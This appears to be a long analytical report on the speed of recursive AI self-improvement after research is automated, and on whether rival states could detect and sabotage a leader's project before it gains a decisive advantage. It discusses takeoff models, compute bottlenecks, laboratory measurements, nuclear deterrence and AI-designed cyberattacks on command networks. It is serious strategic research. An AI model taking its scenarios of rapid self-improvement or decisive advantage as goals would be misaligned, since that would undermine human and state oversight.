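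In their median case, the speed comes mainly from the initial jump. With an r of 1.2 and a labor exponent of 0.3, the equivalent of λ−β is only 0.05, compared with 0.39 for Chan and colleagues, so each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. The model also reduces r as software approaches the ceiling, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. Progress therefore jumps to a much higher speed, accelerates slightly and then slows down.

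If Chan and colleagues are right, recursive self-improvement would start at a familiar pace and rivals would have more than a year to notice it, but most of the improvement would come suddenly at the end. If Forethought's median case is right, the change would be obvious much earlier, at least to anyone who can see inside the laboratory. But the developer might make three years of progress within months of starting, so rivals would need to have a response ready in advance.

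### Forecasts from milestones

Another method is to list the stages on the way to superintelligence and estimate how long each would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland (April 2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of the near future. They first guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each stage to the next without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed them up.

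The forecast starts with an AI that can match the best human programmers, which the scenario places in March 2027. Under its estimates, people alone would probably need about four more years to build an AI that matches the best AI researchers, another 19 years to build one vastly better than them, and a further 95 years to reach superintelligence. But AI is estimated to make software progress 5 times as fast at the first stage, 25 times at the second and 250 times at the third. These speedups compress more than a century of progress into about one year, with superintelligence in April 2028.

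AI 2027's 80% interval for the step it estimated at 95 years ran from 2.4 years to a million years, and its interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. A median from a range that wide is a weak basis for military planning. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the AI 2027 median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced this forecast with a slower one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) focuses on research taste, or judgment about experiments. Taste matters more once AI has automated coding, because extra programmers don't help much when there aren't enough chips to run experiments. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from improvements in taste alone takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as the AI 2027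 forecast.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and manufacturing. Both periods start before research is fully automated, since people might still be choosing the experiments when AI takes over the coding.

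The slower forecast came mainly from a new way of modeling the problem, in particular a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste. Lifland and Kokotajlo based this estimate on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other tasks. This suggests that a government could revise its estimate of the response window by years even if its rivals did nothing differently. In 2026, the AI Futures Project slightly shortened its timelines, but those concern when automation arrives, not how fast progress will be afterwards.

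### Could it happen in days?

The shortest estimates are older than these models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. According to Forethought, he was unsure how long it would take to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, but considered days or weeks plausible. A year earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

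Under the growth equation, if λ−β is 0.3, reaching the asymptote in one week requires a growth rate of about 174 a year on the first day, with efficiency doubling every day and a half. That is nearly 90 times the starting rate in the earlier example. Even if λ−β were as high as 1, progress would have to start 26 times as fast as in that example. Davidson and Houlden's highest value for the initial jump is 32, so current estimates allow a takeoff in about a week, but only in extreme combinations. An AI might also discover a completely new way to make progress, which none of these models includes.

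At the other end, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that software could sustain an intelligence explosion beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In the earlier example, a tenfold improvement would only double the pace of progress.

### From full automation to far-superhuman AI

Only some of these studies estimate the time between full automation and AI that far exceeds human ability. Deriving that time from the other studies requires an assumption about how much progress is enough. Three years of recent progress took AI from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect that the same amount of progress, starting from AI that matches the top human experts in AI research, would produce systems significantly better than people in many broad areas. The table uses three years of progress for their estimate. A stricter definition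 of "far-superhuman" would make the estimated time longer.

The estimates are not fully independent. Davidson is an author of three of them and Lifland of two, and several use the same data on past efficiency gains. Many of the estimates fall between a few months and a few years, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same range.

| Estimate | Time from full automation to far-superhuman AI | Whose figure |
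|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Days or weeks considered plausible | Bostrom's own, as Forethought reports it; starts from human-level AI |
| Eth and Davidson | Months, if r is above 1 | Their own, for "dramatically more advanced" AI |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About 9 months | Inferred from their median dates, July 2027 and April 2028 |
| Forethought | Between 4 and 12 months in the median case | Inferred from the chances of fitting three years of progress into each period |
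| Chan and colleagues | About 17 to 19 months | 17 months to a tenfold pace is their own; 19 months to the asymptote is inferred |
| AI Futures Project | At least a 30% chance of under 1 year and a 60% chance of under 3 years | Inferred from Lifland's odds, which start at the earlier coding milestone |
| Ho and Whitfill, adjusted for fixed computing power | No definite time; progress slows unless the developer adds chips | Inferred from values of r below 1 |

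## What could slow the feedback loop, and what has been measured

The growth equation assumes that every software improvement directly speeds up research. In practice, researchers have to test ideas on scarce chips, find training data and wait for training runs to finish, and some tasks may remain hard to automate long after the rest have been automated. Chan and colleagues treat these as the main frictions besides diminishing returns, which r already captures. Any of them could give rivals more time to respond, but there is little evidence on how much more, and the evidence on chips conflicts.

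### Chips for experiments

A recursion multiplies research labor while the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so its speed depends on how well labor can substitute for computing power. Extra labor helps if careful planning lets researchers learn as much from fewer experiments, but not much if every good idea still needs a large test run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far companies switch from one input to another when prices change. If wages double relative to the price of computing and σ is 2, a company that minimizes its costs uses four times as much computing power per researcher as before. If σ is 0, it keeps the ratio the same whatever the prices, as a bicycle factory buys two wheels for every frame.

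Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build σ into the growth equation by replacing labor with a broader measure of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for research, L is labor and γ is the weight of computing power. If σ is above 1, labor can make up for missing chips, and growth accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β. With equal weights, this effectively halves r, so the earlier example's 1.6 becomes 0.8 and growth slows. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how far research effort can grow. Growth could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

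For a rival with a few months to respond, how high the ceiling is matters more than whether there is one. The table applies the formula to Forethought's 900-fold increase in labor, holding chips fixed and using equal weights.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
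| 1 | 30 times | None |
| 2.58 | About 300 times | None |

A σ of 0.8 rules out runaway growth but still allows an eightfold jump, the same as Forethought's median estimate of the initial speedup. A σ near zero would nearly eliminate the danger of a software-only recursion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labor and computing power are good substitutes.

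Their alternative calculation counts experiments near the scale of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies did not switch to labor. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

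Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, while the original estimate is above it.

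The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Researchers may learn little from very small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones.

Chan and colleagues, including Tom Davidson of Forethought, list several ways around a shortage of chips. AI researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments, choose approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements by reasoning alone. Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

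More efficient software doesn't let a laboratory run more experiments if they have to stay near the frontier, because the frontier model becomes more powerful in the same proportion. Better extrapolation is more promising, since a researcher who can learn from experiments a thousandth the size can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage in extrapolation does not change the conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

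The strongest objection to the low estimate of σ is that the formula treats all labor as alike, and the companies in the data were hiring more people of roughly the same ability. A much better researcher might see which of a hundred experiments is worth running, and data on ordinary hiring can't show how much computing power that would save.

### Data and hard-to-automate tasks

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In math and coding, developers partly avoid this problem by training models on their own successful attempts. AI research suits this method because an agent can change code, run it and measure the result. The method is less suited to biology, where feedback often comes from slow, expensive experiments.

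A data shortage might therefore do little to slow the recursion but leave the resulting AI weaker in areas where success is hard to check. Ord similarly argues that efficiency could in theory rise without limit and still not produce a system that surpasses people at everything. These weak areas would lengthen W if a decisive advantage depended on one of them.

Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow the feedback loop. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the other 10% at their old speed, research goes about nine times as fast. Making the AI even faster would barely help, because the human work already takes up most of the time. Automating the last 10% as well would make research 100 times as fast, if there were enough chips.

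OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that write code, monitor training runs and fix broken infrastructure, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of their output. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

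Such tasks probably delay the start of a recursion more than they slow it afterwards. A developer that still needs people for some of the work has not crossed the red line. Once it has crossed, these tasks lengthen the window only if the AI has taken them over but does them slowly or badly. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which automation can cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research.

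### Training runs and generation time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a larger workforce doesn't by itself shorten that time. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around its own model in seconds, while a new model takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord doubts that the very short loops alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, because their gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

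The growth equation leaves out generation time, and including it changes the result. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth trip around the loop and Aₙ the efficiency after it. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and Aₙ grows without bound.

The first condition holds if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's loop. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the generations keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. Any minimum generation time also rules out an asymptote, however much each generation improves.

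Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each generation takes a year and raises efficiency by the square of its current value. Starting from 10, efficiency reaches 110 after one year, 12,210 after two and about 149 million after three. It never becomes infinite, but that would do little to reassure a rival.

In the earlier example, with a λ of 0.8, a β of 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 2 a year, W reached an asymptote after 20 months without delays. To see how a minimum generation time changes this, suppose that the AI workforce improves only when a new generation is ready, and that the old generation keeps working until then.

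| Generation time | Months until software is 10 times as efficient | Months until 2,150 times | Months until 4.6 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 month | 11 | 21 | 25 |
| 3 months | 12 | 25 | 32 |
| 6 months | 14 | 31 | 42 |

The delay gives rivals little extra time at first but much more later. If each generation takes three months, the tenfold level arrives only about two months later than it would without delays. But rivals have almost seven months between the last two levels, instead of less than two.

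The delay has a proportionally larger effect in a fast takeoff. If full automation made progress eight times as fast on the first day, the equation without delays would put the asymptote at two and a half months, before the first three-month generation was complete. With the delay, software becomes 2,150 times as efficient after nearly seven months instead of just over two. The extra time could allow a rival that needs four months to respond to do so before it is too late.

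Improvements need not take three months, though. A developer can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and can immediately use software that makes the AI cheaper to run. More efficient training also lets a developer reach the same level of ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these methods can go. Ord expects generation times to fall considerably and then reach a minimum, after which growth might continue as a very fast exponential until it approaches some other limit.

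A constant tenfold speedup would be enough to make a recursion dangerous, even without an asymptote. So Ord's result is a good reason to distrust projections in which most of the progress happens in the final days, but not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### What the companies have measured

The most direct measurements come from inside the companies. Anthropic tracks the share of its research that AI does with only high-level supervision, which reached 26% in August 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, whereas before June the agents' total was below the humans'. Its researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with figures like these.

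In a more general account quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though the extent varies by task. This describes how widely staff use AI, not whether progress has sped up.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models.

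METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

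The pace of progress can also double for reasons largely unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so this earlier jump cannot explain the new one, but another change of method could.

More computing power for experiments is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more of it. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress with labor alone then takes about 3.5 times as much labor, but if research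 compute also doubles, twice the labor is enough. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

That would matter a great deal for a software-only recursion, in which the chips stay fixed. It also affects what the acceleration implies about σ. A σ near zero would be very hard to believe if AI labor alone had doubled progress, but if the number of experiments grew along with the labor, progress could double even when the two are poor substitutes.

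### From a faster researcher to a faster field

Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual researchers are much larger than estimates of how much it speeds up overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two can differ. Progress also comes from growth in training compute, so for overall progress to double, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, close to the 12-fold speedup that the company's staff informally report.

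It is very uncertain how much a gain in researcher productivity speeds up overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what Anthropic had then observed. Redwood guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. A tenfold gain would therefore more than double progress by Redwood's estimate, but not by Anthropic's.

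It is also hard to measure how much AI speeds up individual researchers. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Controlled experiments should be more reliable than surveys, but many software developers refused to join one because they did not want to work without AI (METR 2026). Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. The records of time spent on each task were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

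Even Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, described the same result differently. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

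### What a doubled pace implies for the window

None of these figures is an estimate of r. The share of work that AI does on its own measures how far automation has gone, and METR's result measures how fast capabilities are improving. Estimating r requires knowing how much research effort each further doubling of efficiency takes. A laboratory's progress could double because AI took over many tasks at once, then slow down because r was below 1. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

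Progress before full automation is also weak evidence of progress afterwards. Suppose again that AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people. Automating 26% of the work then raises the overall pace by about a third, and automating half doubles it. Automating 90% makes the pace about nine times as fast, and automating all of it makes the pace 100 times as fast. A government that extrapolated in a straight line from the early figures would badly underestimate the last step. But this calculation assumes unlimited chips. If experiments were already the bottleneck, automating the remaining tasks might change very little, and the same extrapolation would lead to an overestimate.

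In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Acceleration before the red line also shortens the window after it, because the time left depends on the current pace. If partial automation doubled the growth rate of efficiency before the developer removed the last people from the research, the asymptote in the example would come 10 months after the crossing instead of 20. Three-month generations would weaken the effect, but software would still become 2,150 times as efficient after about 15 months instead of 25.

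## From faster research to a decisive advantage over rivals

The response window stays open after the takeoff until the leader can either defeat its rivals or shut out their sabotage, and one could take years longer than the other. Let U be the time from crossing the red line to superhuman AI, B the further time the leader needs to build the means of defeating its rivals, and H the further time it needs to put the project out of their reach. The window is then

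W = U + min(B, H).

Estimates of takeoff speed cover only U. In Mazarr's scenario, where a superintelligence blocks every attack at once, H is zero. In other scenarios, the leader still has work to do, and the amount depends on how large its lead is and whether better technology can overcome a nuclear arsenal.

### How a six-month lead becomes five years

A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that a state is in danger when a rival's AI is much better than its own, regardless of how capable either AI is. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack, but a recursion would undermine that confidence.

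Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Suppose the leader crosses the red line six months before its rival, and full automation immediately makes its research ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the line, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubles the pace, the same six-month lead amounts to one year of progress.

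The rival may then automate its own research and follow the same path, six months behind. From then on, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the previous six months. It stays at five years if the leader keeps going at ten times the old pace, grows if the leader accelerates, and shrinks if the leader slows down. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5, the leader's software is 3.3 times as efficient as the rival's when the rival automates its research. It is 6.5 times as efficient six months later, and about 100 times as efficient six months after that.

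Nobody can reliably estimate how much military strength a given number of years of AI progress would provide. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive" because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. If the pace of progress only doubled, two systems six months apart would differ about as much as this year's and last year's do.

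### Whether the lead would last

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, partly because capabilities advanced without a sudden jump from 2022 to 2025 and China kept up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could break this pattern, which is reasonable because people directed the research on both sides in those years. But breaking the pattern would require a large speedup, and the reply doesn't address Wildeford and Delaney's other two doubts, that rivals could steal the leader's AI and that the rivals' nuclear weapons might still deter the leader.

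A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. If research moves at ten times the old pace, a stolen copy that is a month out of date when the thief gets it running is behind by what used to be ten months of progress. That is a much smaller gap than five years, but it will widen again unless the thief keeps stealing or uses the copy to run its own recursion. Even then, a rival with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers. The commenter who defends the proposal counts theft as a form of sabotage because it reduces the leader's relative advantage, even though it damages nothing.

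Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that companies could soon protect their models from theft by the most capable states, and say that doing so might take years of extreme focus. Theft is therefore probably a rival's best hope of keeping up early in a recursion. It becomes less promising if the leader's AI gets good at defending networks, which Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge could happen. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reserves the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position that a state can sustain indefinitely. A lead that rivals can repeatedly steal would not meet that standard, though it could still be enough to win a war in the meantime.

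### Nuclear weapons as a check on the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage as defined here, because a rival that can destroy the leader's cities can still resist.

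Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will easily produce such a monopoly. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, they point out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. A nuclear state can resist pressure in this way as long as it has a secure second strike, meaning it could absorb an attack and still retaliate. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all of the state's weapons, disable the networks its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down its missiles.

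Rodriguez (2026) summarizes Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view, in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. The remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, or 15 weapons out of 300, for example, could still do enormous damage. Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of the 300 weapons, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5%.

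Missile defense could stop some of the surviving weapons. If 15 remain and the attacker's defenses have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is 21%. An attacker with both capabilities is much better off than one with either alone, but it would still be risking its cities on systems it has never been able to test together against a real opponent.

Some strategists would accept worse odds. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says this is still debated, and that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question, not a technological one. So B has no single value even for a given set of weapons, because a reckless government would think itself ready to confront its rivals earlier than a cautious one would.

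The weapons are also hard to find. Seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy, and missing a single submarine could leave the defender with as many as 200 warheads. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Missile trucks are probably easier for AI to find, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. The defender can again respond cheaply, with decoys or netting over roads, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

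AI may help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is searching. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions, among the inventions that might undermine deterrence. They take the phrase from Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist argues that better deception would preserve nuclear deterrence by keeping an attacker from getting a clear enough picture for a disarming strike. His view seems more persuasive when the weaker side is hiding, because the attacker has to see through every deception.

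Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that a state with the ability to dominate might not use it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. This is a reasonable argument against predicting conquest, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether to let a rival gain the ability to dominate, because that government would be relying on the rival's good intentions.

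### What a fast takeoff changes

Winter-Levy and Lalwani both qualify their case to allow for very fast AI progress. For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into an advantage before threatened states adapt their nuclear forces. If it does, a dangerous "window of vulnerability" opens. Lalwani says a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" and advises governments to take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely.

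Cold War submarine tracking is a mild precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was sometimes surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviets were slow to adapt. The advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, but it lasted for years even though technology was advancing at an ordinary pace.

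Adapting slowly could be more dangerous if AI research were fully automated. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. If science sped up appreciably, an adversary might find ways to defeat such a system faster than its owner could modify it. A state that had fallen behind would have to rely on measures it could take in weeks, such as dispersing its launchers and building decoys.

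Winter-Levy expects some delays even if a breakthrough happens overnight. Armed forces would still have to test the new capability, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse an operation with thousands of steps, all without alarming the other side into attacking. He says nobody can know how long this would take. These steps probably add months or more to B for a human government, though perhaps less for one that lets AI do the planning too.

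The dispute over second strikes also affects whether a threat of sabotage deters a developer. Suppose a successful recursion is worth 100 to a developer if it overcomes rivals' nuclear deterrents and 20 if it doesn't, and the developer thinks the chance of overcoming them is one in four. The expected gain, G, is then 40. If the developer loses 20 when sabotage succeeds, the probability of successful sabotage needed to deter it is 67%, compared with 83% if it were certain to overcome those deterrents. But a rival that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it has less reason to carry out the threat.

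### Software first, factories later

Some ways to gain an advantage require little besides better AI, while others require factories. A leader might be able to use a new cyberweapon soon after its AI can design one, but it cannot use new interceptors until thousands of them have been built and launched.

| Route | What it needs besides better AI | How it could close the window | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
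| Cyberattack on infrastructure or nuclear command networks | Access to the networks | Defeating rivals | Short |
| Finding missile trucks in existing satellite data | Little new equipment | Defeating rivals | Short |
| Repairing flaws in the project's own software | Time to install the repairs | Protecting the project | Short |
| Tracking submarines | Satellites, sensors and underwater drones | Defeating rivals | Years |
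| Missile defense | Interceptors, launches and tests | Defeating rivals, protecting the project | Years |
| Burying datacenters | Excavation and new cooling systems | Protecting the project | Years |

Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of an area where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also say that in largely digital areas, threats and countermeasures could both advance at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. These claims are compatible if the second assumes that both sides have similar AI, since a rival five years of progress behind might not keep pace.

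Cyberattack is also the route Winter-Levy considers most likely to weaken a nuclear deterrent. It might delay a retaliatory order long enough for the attacker to find more weapons. It would probably not be enough alone, because nuclear states use several separate networks and some have prepared to lose all of them. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leadership was destroyed. An attacker also cannot test its malware on the real networks without risking a war. The quick routes therefore look more likely to give a leader subnuclear dominance than a strategic monopoly.

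The slow routes to a decisive advantage depend on industry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who take the danger of a monopoly very seriously, say that superintelligence might provide the technical plan for a missile defense that could stop a retaliatory strike, but that the speed of building it could still depend on a country's existing factories. They also point out that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, creating supply chains for specialized materials and complying with regulations all take time.

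Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defense that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Attackers currently have the advantage because decoys are cheaper than interceptors.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could reverse this. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, and that a country with a large lead could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He supports the estimate with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%, most of which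 is mental work that AI might do.

These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale suggests. If research, administration and sales cost nothing, production would still cost the companies 31% to 51% of their present total spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of this reduction, because part of the production work is engineering and many components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

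In Pimpale's illustration of the arms race, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, and the balance tips when the interceptor costs $100,000. This requires an even larger change, a hundredfold reduction, because a tenfold one would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. However, an attacker that had already destroyed most of the other side's missiles would need far fewer interceptors, so missile defense might become useful before it became cheap. On his own timetable, this would still be years away.

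### A fast takeoff followed by slow construction

If a decisive advantage requires construction, a rival may have plenty of time to respond even after a takeoff that was too fast to stop. The table assumes a response lag, T, of four months. All times are illustrative and are measured in months from the crossing or, for B and H, from the arrival of superhuman AI.

| Case | U | B | H | W | Can a four-month response arrive in time? |
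|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader needs missile defense, and the project stays vulnerable until it is underground | 2 | 36 | 24 | 26 | Yes |
| The leader needs missile defense, but its AI can soon block all sabotage | 2 | 36 | 1 | 3 | No |
| A cyberattack is enough to defeat rivals | 2 | 1 | 24 | 3 | No |
| A cyberattack is enough, but the takeoff is slow | 12 | 1 | 24 | 13 | Yes |

If takeoff lasts two months, a rival that needs four months to respond will be in time only if both later steps are slow. Even if missile defenses take a long time to build, that doesn't help a rival that can no longer reach the project, or one facing a leader that never needs missile defenses.

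H is different for each kind of attack, because an AI could secure the project's software long before anyone could protect its buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that no one can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one takes three to five times as long to build as a standard one, which adds several years. A rival that responds after four months might therefore be too late for covert sabotage but still able to launch missiles. It would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed country. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states might accept that risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion.

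Spoiling a training run can prevent a superhuman AI from existing, but once it exists, the leader can keep copies in several places, and destroying one datacenter doesn't erase them. Pimpale argues for this reason that sabotage works only if it comes early. That is too strong if the leader still has to build its weapons, because a rival can attack the chips the AI runs on and the factories and launch sites the weapons need. Those targets are also easier to see. Winter-Levy notes that other states could watch a leader filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defense, but might never learn that it had become much better at analyzing the intelligence it already collects.

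## How long rivals need to detect, decide and sabotage

Satellites might not detect that a developer had handed AI research over to machines. A software feedback loop needs no new chips or buildings, and only people with access to the laboratory would know that humans had stopped choosing the experiments. The response lag, T, therefore begins with a period in which a rival may notice nothing unusual, followed by the time it needs to decide, act and have an effect.

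### What a recursion looks like from outside

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and datacenters. He thinks these are weak guides to progress because new algorithms, new model architectures or ways of learning from less data can matter as much as hardware.

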